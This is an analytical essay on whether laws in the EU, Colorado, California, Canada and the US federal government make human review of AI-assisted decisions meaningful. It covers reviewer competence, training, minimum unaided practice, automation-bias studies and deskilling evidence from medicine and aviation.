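Under the duties set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Article doesn't define necessary competence or specify how to measure it. As evidence of competence, a hospital could offer a doctor's licence, a certificate from the software company or the results of a test on real scans, and the Article gives no basis for choosing between them.

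It also doesn't explain how reviewers are to stay competent. Suppose a hospital's endoscopists got worse at finding adenomas without AI, as happened at the four Polish centres. Article 26 would require the hospital to monitor the AI system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months, but not to check how its doctors perform with the AI switched off. The doctors' licences and certificates would remain valid despite the decline.

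The provider's instructions could fill part of this gap, because deployers must follow them. A provider could require reviewers to pass a yearly test of unaided performance, and a hospital that ignored this would risk breaching Article 26. However, providers have little commercial reason to add such a requirement if a competitor's product comes with fewer demands. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, so they largely decide how many reviewers to hire and how many cases to give them.

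### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado passed a law on AI in high-stakes decisions in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* already distinguish solely automated processing from "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing. "Human reviewed" covers cases where a person looks at the output without considering it meaningfully, so a cursory check does not count as a human decision.

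Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead applies when an AI output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A system can therefore fall under the law even if a person makes every final decision. Tools that only summarise, organise or draft material for human review are exempt, but some tools are hard to classify. For example, Nevada's appeals tool drafts text for a referee, but that text also recommends who should win.

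An outsider can rarely prove that a score influenced a recruiter, because the influence happens in the recruiter's head. The rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 therefore shift the burden of proof to the deployer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article on recruiting, quotes the adopted text. If the system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision, the output is presumed to be a material influence unless the deployer can show otherwise.

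To rebut the presumption, a deployer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. It can show that this person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI output. It can also show that they had the time reasonably necessary for this, the authority to conduct their own review, and expertise in the subject. Evidence that the deployer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps. These factors are close to the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed, but they don't cover whether the reviewer wanted to do the job properly.

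In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score during the decision. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's own review. But if the manager consults only the AI's ranking and picks whoever comes first, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

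The example separates a real review from an obvious rubber stamp, but it is less helpful when a manager looks at the score first. A low score could lead the manager to ask a candidate harder questions or read the work samples less generously. The file would still contain an interview and an assessment, and both would appear independent of the score. Wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists in the mammogram experiment even though they also had the primary evidence in front of them.

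A judgment the manager recorded before seeing the score would be much better evidence. The law firm Ogletree reported that the August draft of the rules, now superseded, expressly mentioned such a record as a way to rebut the presumption. Under the adopted rules, an employer could still offer one as part of its evidence of an independent review, but it would need to plan to record the judgment before the manager sees the score.

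Evidence of disagreement has a different weakness. A manager who hires the candidate ranked sixth has clearly not copied the ranking, but may have made a worse choice. An employer could also encourage a few harmless departures from the ranking just to have them on file.

Staney doubts that many hiring teams could produce the required evidence today, because recruiters have tracked the speed of their decisions but not how they reached them. This is one practitioner's impression, but review time is easy to check because the hiring software probably has the timestamps. A recruiter who gets through 200 applications in two hours spends an average of 36 seconds on each, and the employer would have to argue that this was enough.

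Business groups objected to the presumption in the draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said the presumption should be narrower. A court has paused enforcement of the law while the AI company xAI challenges it.

If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law does not cover the tool's use in that decision, and the rejected candidate has no right under the law to an explanation or a second review. This makes sense if the hiring manager reached an independent and competent judgment. But if the manager worked hard and no longer knew what to look for, the candidate loses the second review when it might have helped.

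### Review on request in Colorado

When a covered tool influences a rejection, the deployer has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. If the person asks for more information, the deployer has 15 days to provide it. If they ask for a human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. A job applicant who hears on day 30 and immediately asks for a review could wait until day 75, when the employer may well have hired someone else.

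People can also ask the deployer to correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If a lender has the wrong income for an applicant, the applicant can have it corrected. If all the data are right and the model has still misjudged the applicant, human review is the only legal remedy, so the reviewer's ability matters a great deal.

Under the statute, human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, is trained to conduct the review, and considers the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations and the main factors that produced it. The deployer doesn't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets. The developer must supply instructions for human review where applicable.

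The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". This rules out automatic approval but is harder to apply to a reviewer who reads the file carefully, remains unsure and decides the system is probably right. The statute doesn't make clear how often a reviewer can do this before it becomes a default.

Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. Such a rule would prevent an agency from organising its appeals as Nevada has, with an AI tool drafting the appeal decision. It also means that some people in the organisation must be able to do the work without AI. The earlier result can still sway reviewers, however, because they are entitled to information about the original output and presumably know that the first decision went against the applicant.

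The deployer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute doesn't define this phrase and leaves the attorney general to clarify the right by rule. If an employer rejected 20,000 applicants a year and 5 percent of them asked for a review, it would have to conduct 1,000 reviews. At 30 minutes each, these would take 500 hours, or about twelve and a half working weeks for one person. A large company could afford this, but a small charity with many applicants might not.

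The limit could also reward deployers for cutting their human expertise. A company that has dismissed most of its experienced recruiters will find it expensive to bring in people who can review applications by hand, and can then argue that reviews are commercially unreasonable. SIFMA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules* (2026), from a securities industry trade association, urged the attorney general to let businesses expressly refuse reviews in some situations. Clear exceptions would at least be predictable. A general appeal to cost is more troubling, because the deployer partly caused that cost by letting its human expertise decline.

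### California's test for human involvement

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which can include even a spreadsheet, according to the National Law Review. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

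Human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a reviewer meets all three, the technology falls outside the rules.

The same hiring manager's review can therefore have a different legal effect in each state. In California, a manager who understands the score, reads the application and can reject the recommendation keeps the system outside the rules. In Colorado, the law presumes that the score influenced this manager, and the employer has to produce evidence that it didn't. California's approach gives businesses a stronger reason to keep a person in the process from the start, but also a stronger reason to overstate what that person does.

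California defines competence in terms of the tool. A recruiter may know that a score of 82 means "strong match" and that the model handles career breaks badly, but be unable to judge an electrician's work history. Colorado's rebuttal evidence includes expertise in the subject, which is closer to what a reviewer needs to find an error.

Where California's rules apply, a business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The exceptions include tools that a business uses solely to assess ability to do a job, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The rules also cover fewer organisations than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households.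 Colorado's rules have no minimum size and include nonprofits.

### How the tests compare

The table lists Colorado's two tests separately because one covers the evidence that puts a tool outside the law's scope and the other covers what a reviewer must do after a rejection.

| Legal test | Competence | Authority | Time | Independent information | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidelines | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change the decision | Not specified | All relevant data | Organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
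| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but the extent of profiling matters | Organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| EU AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" authority, including the ability to reject an output | Not specified, though deployers must provide "necessary" support | Not specified, though reviewers must be able to interpret the output | No presumption about individual decisions |
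| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Expertise in the subject | Authority to conduct an independent review | Time reasonably necessary | Substantial information other than the output | Deployer, once it has reviewed the output |
| Colorado, review on request | Training in how to conduct the review | Authority to approve, modify or override | 45-day deadline, but no minimum time per case | Relevant primary evidence that is available | Deployer must keep records that show compliance |
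| California privacy rules | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Authority to make or change the decision | Not specified | Any other relevant information | No presumption that the output determined the decision |

Authority is the easiest condition to write into law, and probably the easiest to satisfy on paper. A company can state in a job description that reviewers may reject any output, even if managers discourage them from rejecting any, as some did in Poland's job centres. Time has received less attention, although the other conditions are of no use to a reviewer who lacks it. Colorado's rebuttal test is the only one in the table that expressly includes time, so it is the best suited to exposing a caseload too large for anyone to review properly.

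### A diligent reviewer who is no longer skilled

Suppose the Nevada referee spends 40 minutes on the file and opens every document in it. The referee has completed the required training, understands how the AI tool works and is free to reject the draft. The referee finds the doctor's letter, but after two years of editing drafts has forgotten how the law treats people who quit because of illness. The letter seems irrelevant, so the referee signs the refusal.

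The referee would probably pass all of these tests if they applied to the appeal. The review was more than a token gesture, as the GDPR guidelines require, and more than the symbolic act the Amsterdam appeal court found at Uber. A British court would have good reason to call the referee's involvement meaningful. Under California's test, the referee could interpret the output, analysed the other relevant information and had authority to change the result. Under Colorado's, the deployer could show independent analysis and adequate time, and would probably cite the referee's job title and years of service as proof of expertise.

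Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how strongly people rely on a score in practice. An agency whose referees approve nearly every draft may well be drawing strongly on the tool, but that would establish only that the decision was automated in the legal sense, not why the referees approved the drafts. The drafts may have been good, or the referees may have lost the ability to recognise a bad one.

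These tests rely on what a regulator can check afterwards, such as access rights, training records and time spent on a file. They are useful because they can expose a reviewer who never opened the evidence or had no power to act on it. Skill is harder to infer from such records. The Polish endoscopists would have looked highly competent in theirs both before and after their unaided detection rate fell.

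Regulators could read "necessary competence" in the AI Act and "expertise" in Colorado's rules more strictly, since both terms are broad enough to include evidence of recent performance. Colorado's attorney general is in the stronger position because the deployer has to rebut the presumption, and the attorney general could argue that a job title alone is weak evidence. A European regulator could ask a hospital how it knows that its reviewers are still competent. However, neither law expressly requires a deployer to have measured its reviewers' competence. The records that Colorado's statute gives as examples are software version numbers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks, which describe the system rather than its reviewers.

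Colorado's reviews on request could produce some useful data, since a person conducts them without AI. Suppose 50 rejected applicants ask for a review and the reviewers reverse ten of the decisions. Two years later, another 50 ask and the reviewers reverse only two. The drop could mean that the AI system has improved or that the reviewers have become worse at finding mistakes, but the employer could present it as proof that the system has improved.

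## Mandatory training for reviewers

A regulator who doubts that reviewers are competent can require deployers to train them. The EU, Canada and the US federal government already require this in some form. Training is convenient to require because a deployer can buy a course without hiring anyone, and an inspector can easily check who attended. Whether it helps reviewers catch errors depends largely on what they learn, since a person can understand an AI tool well and still follow its bad advice.

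### Article 4 and the Digital Omnibus

The broadest duty is in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the original wording next to the current one. The original required organisations to do their best to give employees, and anyone else who operated AI for them, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

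The Act didn't define a sufficient level. According to official answers reproduced in AESIA's *Article 4*, a page from Spain's AI agency, the original duty didn't require employers to measure what their employees knew or to issue certificates. Employers could simply keep an internal record of the training, but just asking staff to read the system's instructions might not be enough.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened the duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers said that a strict duty didn't suit every type of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. In exchange, the European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives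 must recommend common objectives.

The new wording may change little for a bank that already ran a course, because the old wording didn't require anyone to test the results either. But if a bank's reviewers couldn't interpret a credit score, a regulator could once have argued that their literacy was insufficient, whereas now the bank can reply that it took measures to support their literacy. For high-risk systems, regulators can still use the separate training requirement in Article 26 once it applies.

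The penalty for breaching Article 4 is also unclear. Cabral (2025), a legal analysis written before the amendment, points out that the Act's own list of fines leaves out Article 4. That doesn't rule out penalties under national law. The company blog 9am.works (2026) quotes a Commission document from July 2026 as saying that national authorities would start enforcing the rules on 2 August and "could impose penalties".

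In *AI literacy*, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, encourages organisations to go beyond the minimum by recording what each training course covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It also recommends checking whether the course met its objectives and offering refreshers when systems or their uses change. The regulator warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it results in harm.

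### Training rules in Canada and the US government

Canada links training to the stakes of the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess a system's impact before using it. The assessment assigns an impact level from I to IV. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level reflects possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision.

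The training has to cover the system's design, function and implementation, so that employees can review, explain and oversee its decisions. The Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* lists the requirements by level. Level I requires no training. At level II employees need documentation on the system's design and functionality, and at level III they must also complete training courses. Level IV adds recurring courses and a way to verify that employees have completed them. Since recurring courses are required only at level IV, a department with a level III system could train an officer only once.

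The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance. This would make it harder for a department to ignore the training rule, though the signature would be only as informative as the training records it is based on.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo requiring US federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists seven practices, including "sufficient training and assessment of the human operators". Requiring assessment potentially makes this rule stronger than Article 4, but the memo sets no pass mark or fixed interval for renewal.

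Agencies had a year to show they were following the practices, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. The National Law Review reports that agencies must pause or stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, and must publicly justify any waiver. Losing a tool is a serious sanction for an agency that depends on it. But the memo covers only federal agencies, so it would not protect the Nevada worker, whose appeal is before a state agency.

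### Matching the training to the problem

"Training" can mean at least three things, each addressing a different reason the Nevada referee might have missed the problem with the draft.

| What the training teaches | Cause of decline it addresses | What the referee might learn |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI system works | Output beyond the reviewer's competence, in part | The tool sometimes leaves documents out of its drafts |
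| How to notice over-reliance | Automation bias | Read the file before the draft, even after forty good drafts |
| How to do the task without AI | Deskilling | How the law treats people who quit because of illness |

A referee who knows how the tool tends to behave may look for the doctor's letter, but must also know the law to understand why the letter matters. Training cannot fix the fourth cause, which is that reviewers have too many cases.

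The existing duties mostly concern the AI system. Canada's documentation and courses cover how the system works, and the AI Act's definition of literacy is about AI rather than the reviewer's own field, such as unemployment law or radiology. Even proposals for stricter training have this gap. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) proposes three tiers of training, with the most demanding for people who oversee high-risk systems. That tier would teach them to recognise malfunctions, detect bias and know when to override the system, but it doesn't mention keeping up their own skill at the work the system has taken over.

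Lawmakers may be assuming that reviewers already know how to do their jobs. That is reasonable when an AI tool is first introduced, because every reviewer has written decisions without it. It becomes less reasonable as those reviewers get out of practice and new ones join who have only edited the tool's drafts.

### Evidence on training against automation bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on people working with automated systems. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions had not prevented it. Much of this research simulated flying or process control, where the automation was far simpler than a tool that writes legal decisions.

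Some courses did reduce the bias, even though they failed to prevent it. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues tested people working alone or in pairs in a simulated cockpit. Those trained about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the system, but they were no better at noticing a problem it had failed to flag. This is discouraging for the Nevada referee, who has to notice that a document is missing.

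Training can also let reviewers experience the system's failures instead of just hearing about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with the help of software that diagnosed faults. Participants who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't, though the training did not eliminate the tendency to check too little. This small laboratory study doesn't show whether the effect would last for months.

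The study that comes closest to showing what a literacy duty produces took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent did so.

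The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then graded the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent in the error-free group and 73.3 percent in the other. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other.

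The average probably understates the harm of wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's recommendations were correct. If the correct ones did no harm, the physicians lost about 28 points on the cases where the advice was wrong.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether, or how much, it helped. The AI's advice also contained errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would accept from a tool in daily use. Still, the trial shows that a deployer can't treat 20 hours of AI training, including critical evaluation, as proof that its reviewers will resist bad advice.

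A later trial with a similar design suggests that physicians also need help while they are making decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the difference came from what was on the screen. However, the traffic light is another automated signal that physicians may trust too much, and it will be green when all the models make the same mistake.

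There is less evidence on training reviewers in the underlying task. Sánchez notes that more experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment showed less automation bias, though they still showed some. Years of reading mammograms are not the same as a refresher course, and the radiologists may have differed in ways other than experience. Still, people who can judge an image for themselves are plausibly better able to resist bad advice. If so, a law that funds AI courses but lets professional training lapse may neglect the more useful kind of training.

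### Attendance records

The 44 physicians in Pakistan could all have shown an employer the same record of 20 hours' training, but the employer could not have learned from it how they would perform when the advice was wrong.

Regulators and deployers still have reasons to like such records. An inspector can go through hundreds of them in a day without knowing anything about medicine or benefits law, and a deployer knows exactly what it has to do and what it will cost. Neither has to answer the hard question of what counts as a competent review.

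This also affects which courses deployers buy. Velasco and colleagues argue that corporate AI training usually aims at productivity, whereas the law addresses how systems fail and cause harm. A recruiter could learn from such a course how to get the tool to summarise 200 applications without learning which applicants it tends to misjudge. Training providers can also sell courses that look compliant but don't test whether participants have learned anything.

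Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. An updated version of their brief, also published by Interface, omits this statement but still calls for better ways to measure results. Both versions cite a review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public. They therefore recommend postponing any certificate until there is a sound way to measure what people have learned.

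Their caution makes sense for a general certificate, because it is hard to say what "understanding AI" consists of. A narrower skill is easier to test and doesn't require a validated scale of AI literacy. For example, an agency can give a referee a case file and a draft that leaves out a doctor's letter, then check whether the referee notices the omission.

### The case for a basic duty

Even a modest training requirement may be worthwhile. A recruiter who doesn't know that a hiring tool handles career breaks badly can't correct for it, however much time and authority the employer provides. Gaube and colleagues treat training as part of oversight, because oversight doesn't arise by itself and someone has to assign people to the role and prepare them for it. Training is probably necessary for a reviewer to be effective, though it is not sufficient.

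Training also costs little compared with the other options. A two-hour course for 50 reviewers takes 100 hours in total, or about two and a half weeks of work for one person, whereas limiting caseloads could mean hiring several more reviewers. Basic material already exists, such as Finland's free *Elements of AI* course, which Velasco and colleagues say more than a million people have completed.

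Training may also help people benefit more from good AI advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that AI support brings larger benefits when physicians also have AI literacy training. That benefits patients, but a regulator concerned with oversight would also want to know whether training helps physicians when the advice is bad.

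The main risk of a basic training duty is that people will treat it as sufficient. A hospital might cite its training register as evidence that its doctors can catch the AI's errors. Training could also make reviewers overconfident, although the trials described here did not test for that. A regulator can reduce the first problem by stating in the rule that attendance doesn't prove competence.

### What a stronger rule would specify

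A stronger rule would require trainees to work through cases in which the AI is wrong. The deployer could take these from its own corrected decisions and from failures the provider knows about. For Nevada's tool, obvious choices would be drafts that cite the wrong state law or ignore part of the file, since officials found both faults in testing. Drafts with missing documents deserve extra attention because Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias did not help people notice what the system had failed to flag.

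Training cases in which the AI is wrong should also be convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first unaided and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 92 percent of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, and only 35 percent of the time if it had one. A course built around obvious errors would not prepare reviewers for this, so trainees need to see a wrong answer with a citation that appears to support it, and practise working out why it doesn't.

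Most practice drafts should be correct. If every one contains an error, reviewers can do well by rejecting everything, without learning to tell good drafts from bad. A lower error rate is also closer to the job, where the difficulty is staying alert through a long run of good drafts.

Medical schools have begun to try practical training in using AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then did a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. An agency could run similar training with closed appeals if it removed personal details and had an experienced lawyer confirm the right answers.

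Feedback should come soon after each case. In ordinary work, a referee who signs a bad draft rarely hears about it, particularly if the worker gives up, so the missed error looks to the referee like a correct decision. In a course, the trainer can open the doctor's letter, show where the draft should have dealt with it and ask what the referee looked at instead. The answer also helps the trainer identify the cause, which matters because a referee who never opened the letter needs different training from one who read it but didn't know the law.

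The rule would need a pass standard based on the reviewer's decisions, since a reviewer could get full marks on a quiz about how language models work and still approve an incorrect draft decision. The standard should count both missed errors and false alarms. The deployer should not assign live cases to anyone who hasn't met it, because otherwise reviewers would only have to attend the course and complete the exercises.

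Reviewers need to renew their training because people forget and because the AI changes. Velasco and colleagues propose that organisations assess the competence of people overseeing high-risk systems at least once a year, or when the system changes. If an update to Nevada's tool stopped it from leaving out documents but caused it to misread medical evidence, last year's course would have prepared referees for the wrong error. The yearly interval is a judgment call, since none of these trials measured how long the effects of training last. Deployers could shorten or lengthen it once they have results from a few rounds.

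This training costs more than a video and a sign-in sheet, but the amounts are moderate. If an agency gave 50 referees one full day of training a year, it would take 400 hours in total, or ten weeks of work for one person. The agency would also have to pay someone to prepare new cases each year, because referees would remember which of the old drafts were wrong and tell their colleagues.

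## Minimum practice without AI

A referee who passes a training course in January may not decide another case without AI until the following January. Requiring a minimum amount of practice keeps the skill in use during those months. The EU's AI Act sets no such minimum for people who oversee AI, but US regulators have long set minimums for reactor operators, airline pilots and doctors who read mammograms.

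### Reactors, airlines and mammograms

The most demanding of these rules applies to nuclear power plants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, a reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter, which is about a week and a half of full-time work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work, including a full tour of the plant, under a qualified colleague before returning.

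Operators must also pass an operating test every year. An operator could easily spend 56 uneventful hours in a control room each quarter, so the standard retraining programme includes practice for emergencies. Operators practise for a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and for rarer faults, such as control rods that won't move, every two years. They can use a simulator if it behaves like their own plant. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aim to observe the control room and the retraining each quarter, according to NRC guidance.

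The airline rule is lighter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* bars pilots from airline service unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of airplane, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more while supervised by a check pilot, a pilot who assesses others. One takeoff must include a simulated engine failure, and the check pilot can require extra manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes requalifying in the simulator as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

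The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 900.12 Quality standards* requires a doctor who reads mammograms to interpret at least 960 examinations in 24 months. A doctor who falls short must read 240 under direct supervision, or enough to reach 960 if that is fewer. The clinic must keep the records for inspectors.

These rules stop people from giving up the task, but they don't stop them from relying on automation while they do it. The airline rule doesn't require pilots to turn off the autopilot, and the mammogram rule doesn't mention AI. A radiologist who reads all 960 examinations with AI marks on the screen still meets the minimum. A regulator who copied the mammogram rule for people who review AI decisions would have to specify that only unaided work counts.

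The NRC has dropped the fixed number for plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules. It published the final rules on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own programme to keep operators in practice, and the NRC must approve it. Operators take an examination at least every 24 months, and those who fail come off duty until they retrain and pass. This approach lets the amount of practice vary with the reactor's design, but it requires a regulator with enough expertise to recognise a weak programme, which a state benefits or banking regulator may not have.

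### Manual flying and the missing number

Aviation regulators have spent more than a decade trying to keep pilots in practice at flying by hand. An early warning came from a study of 30 experienced US airline pilots that the Flight Safety Foundation published in 2010. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that the pilots flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments. They needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet federal standards, but their averages ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. Yet 80 percent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The results show that the pilots were poor judges of their own ability, though one set of scores can't show that their skills had declined.

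Later research linked the weakness to practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. They also cite a 2014 simulator study in which pilots who relied on automation retained their skill at controlling the aircraft better than the mental skills flying requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. The second result is more worrying for AI oversight because a referee's or loan officer's work is almost entirely mental.

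The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in January 2013 with an alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), which said that an analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. In April, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published similar advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), which stated that its recommendations were not mandatory. In July, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco. Investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation and let the airspeed fall. In November, the FAA published a binding rule that added manually flown departures and arrivals to simulator training, but airlines had until 2019 to comply.

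In January 2016 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported on whether these measures were working. Its auditors had visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but said that no industry-wide analysis supported this figure. Nobody knew how often pilots flew by hand, so it was impossible to tell whether the 2013 alert had changed anything.

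Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but its own senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them, so the pilots got almost no practice. Formal evaluations didn't provide it either. A pilot authorised to conduct them said that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

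The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to its new training rule, but the auditors replied that it hadn't explained how it knew the new requirements would be sufficient.

An FAA advisory committee considered a quota for manual flying. In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-9*, the committee's working group advised airlines against rules such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless they had scientific evidence for the number, and said it knew of none. The FAA repeated the advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which leaves the captain to decide when conditions are suitable for manual flying. The agency later designed a survey to ask 324 operators what they had done in response. It then issued a broader circular, *Flightpath Management* (November 2022). Werfelman (2022) reported in *New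 Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying, but the final version again consists of guidance and recommended practices.

The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox argues that knowledge workers need structured practice without AI, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". US airline pilots must train and pass checks on manual manoeuvres, but the FAA only encourages hand flying on ordinary flights and has never specified how much they should do.

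### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

An airline may neglect manual practice because it is shortsighted. Gan and Gan show that an organisation could also let skills lapse even if it foresaw the consequences and paid for every error itself.

In their model, staff look for a particular kind of error with help from an automated checker. Their chance of finding it depends on the total evidence from three sources, which the model adds together: what an untrained person would notice (B), what the staff's skill contributes (K) and what the checker contributes (G). If staff wrongly reject 5 percent of good work, the formula is:

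Detection rate = Φ(√(B + K + G) − 1.645)

Φ is the standard normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability, and 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent. Skill fades without practice and training, which cost money. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises their cost plus the harm from missed errors.

Putting numbers into the formula shows why a better checker makes skill less attractive. Suppose an organisation can pay to raise its staff's skill from 1 to 2. With the weakest checker in the paper (G = 2.25), this raises detection from about 59 to 68 percent, which may be worth the money. With the strongest (G = 16), it raises detection from 99.4 to 99.6 percent, which probably isn't. But if the checker stops working, staff detect 44 percent with the training and 30 percent without it. The organisation gets this larger benefit only during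 failures, so it gives the benefit little weight when failures are rare.

Gan and Gan then simulate three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each runs for a long period without failures before its checker stops working.

| Checker | Share of routine practice kept | Detection with checker | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
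| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice and only a little training. Its staff miss fewer than 1 error in 100 while the checker works, but 78.5 percent of errors when it fails, close to the 87.4 percent that people with no specific training would miss. They regain most of their lost performance within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once.

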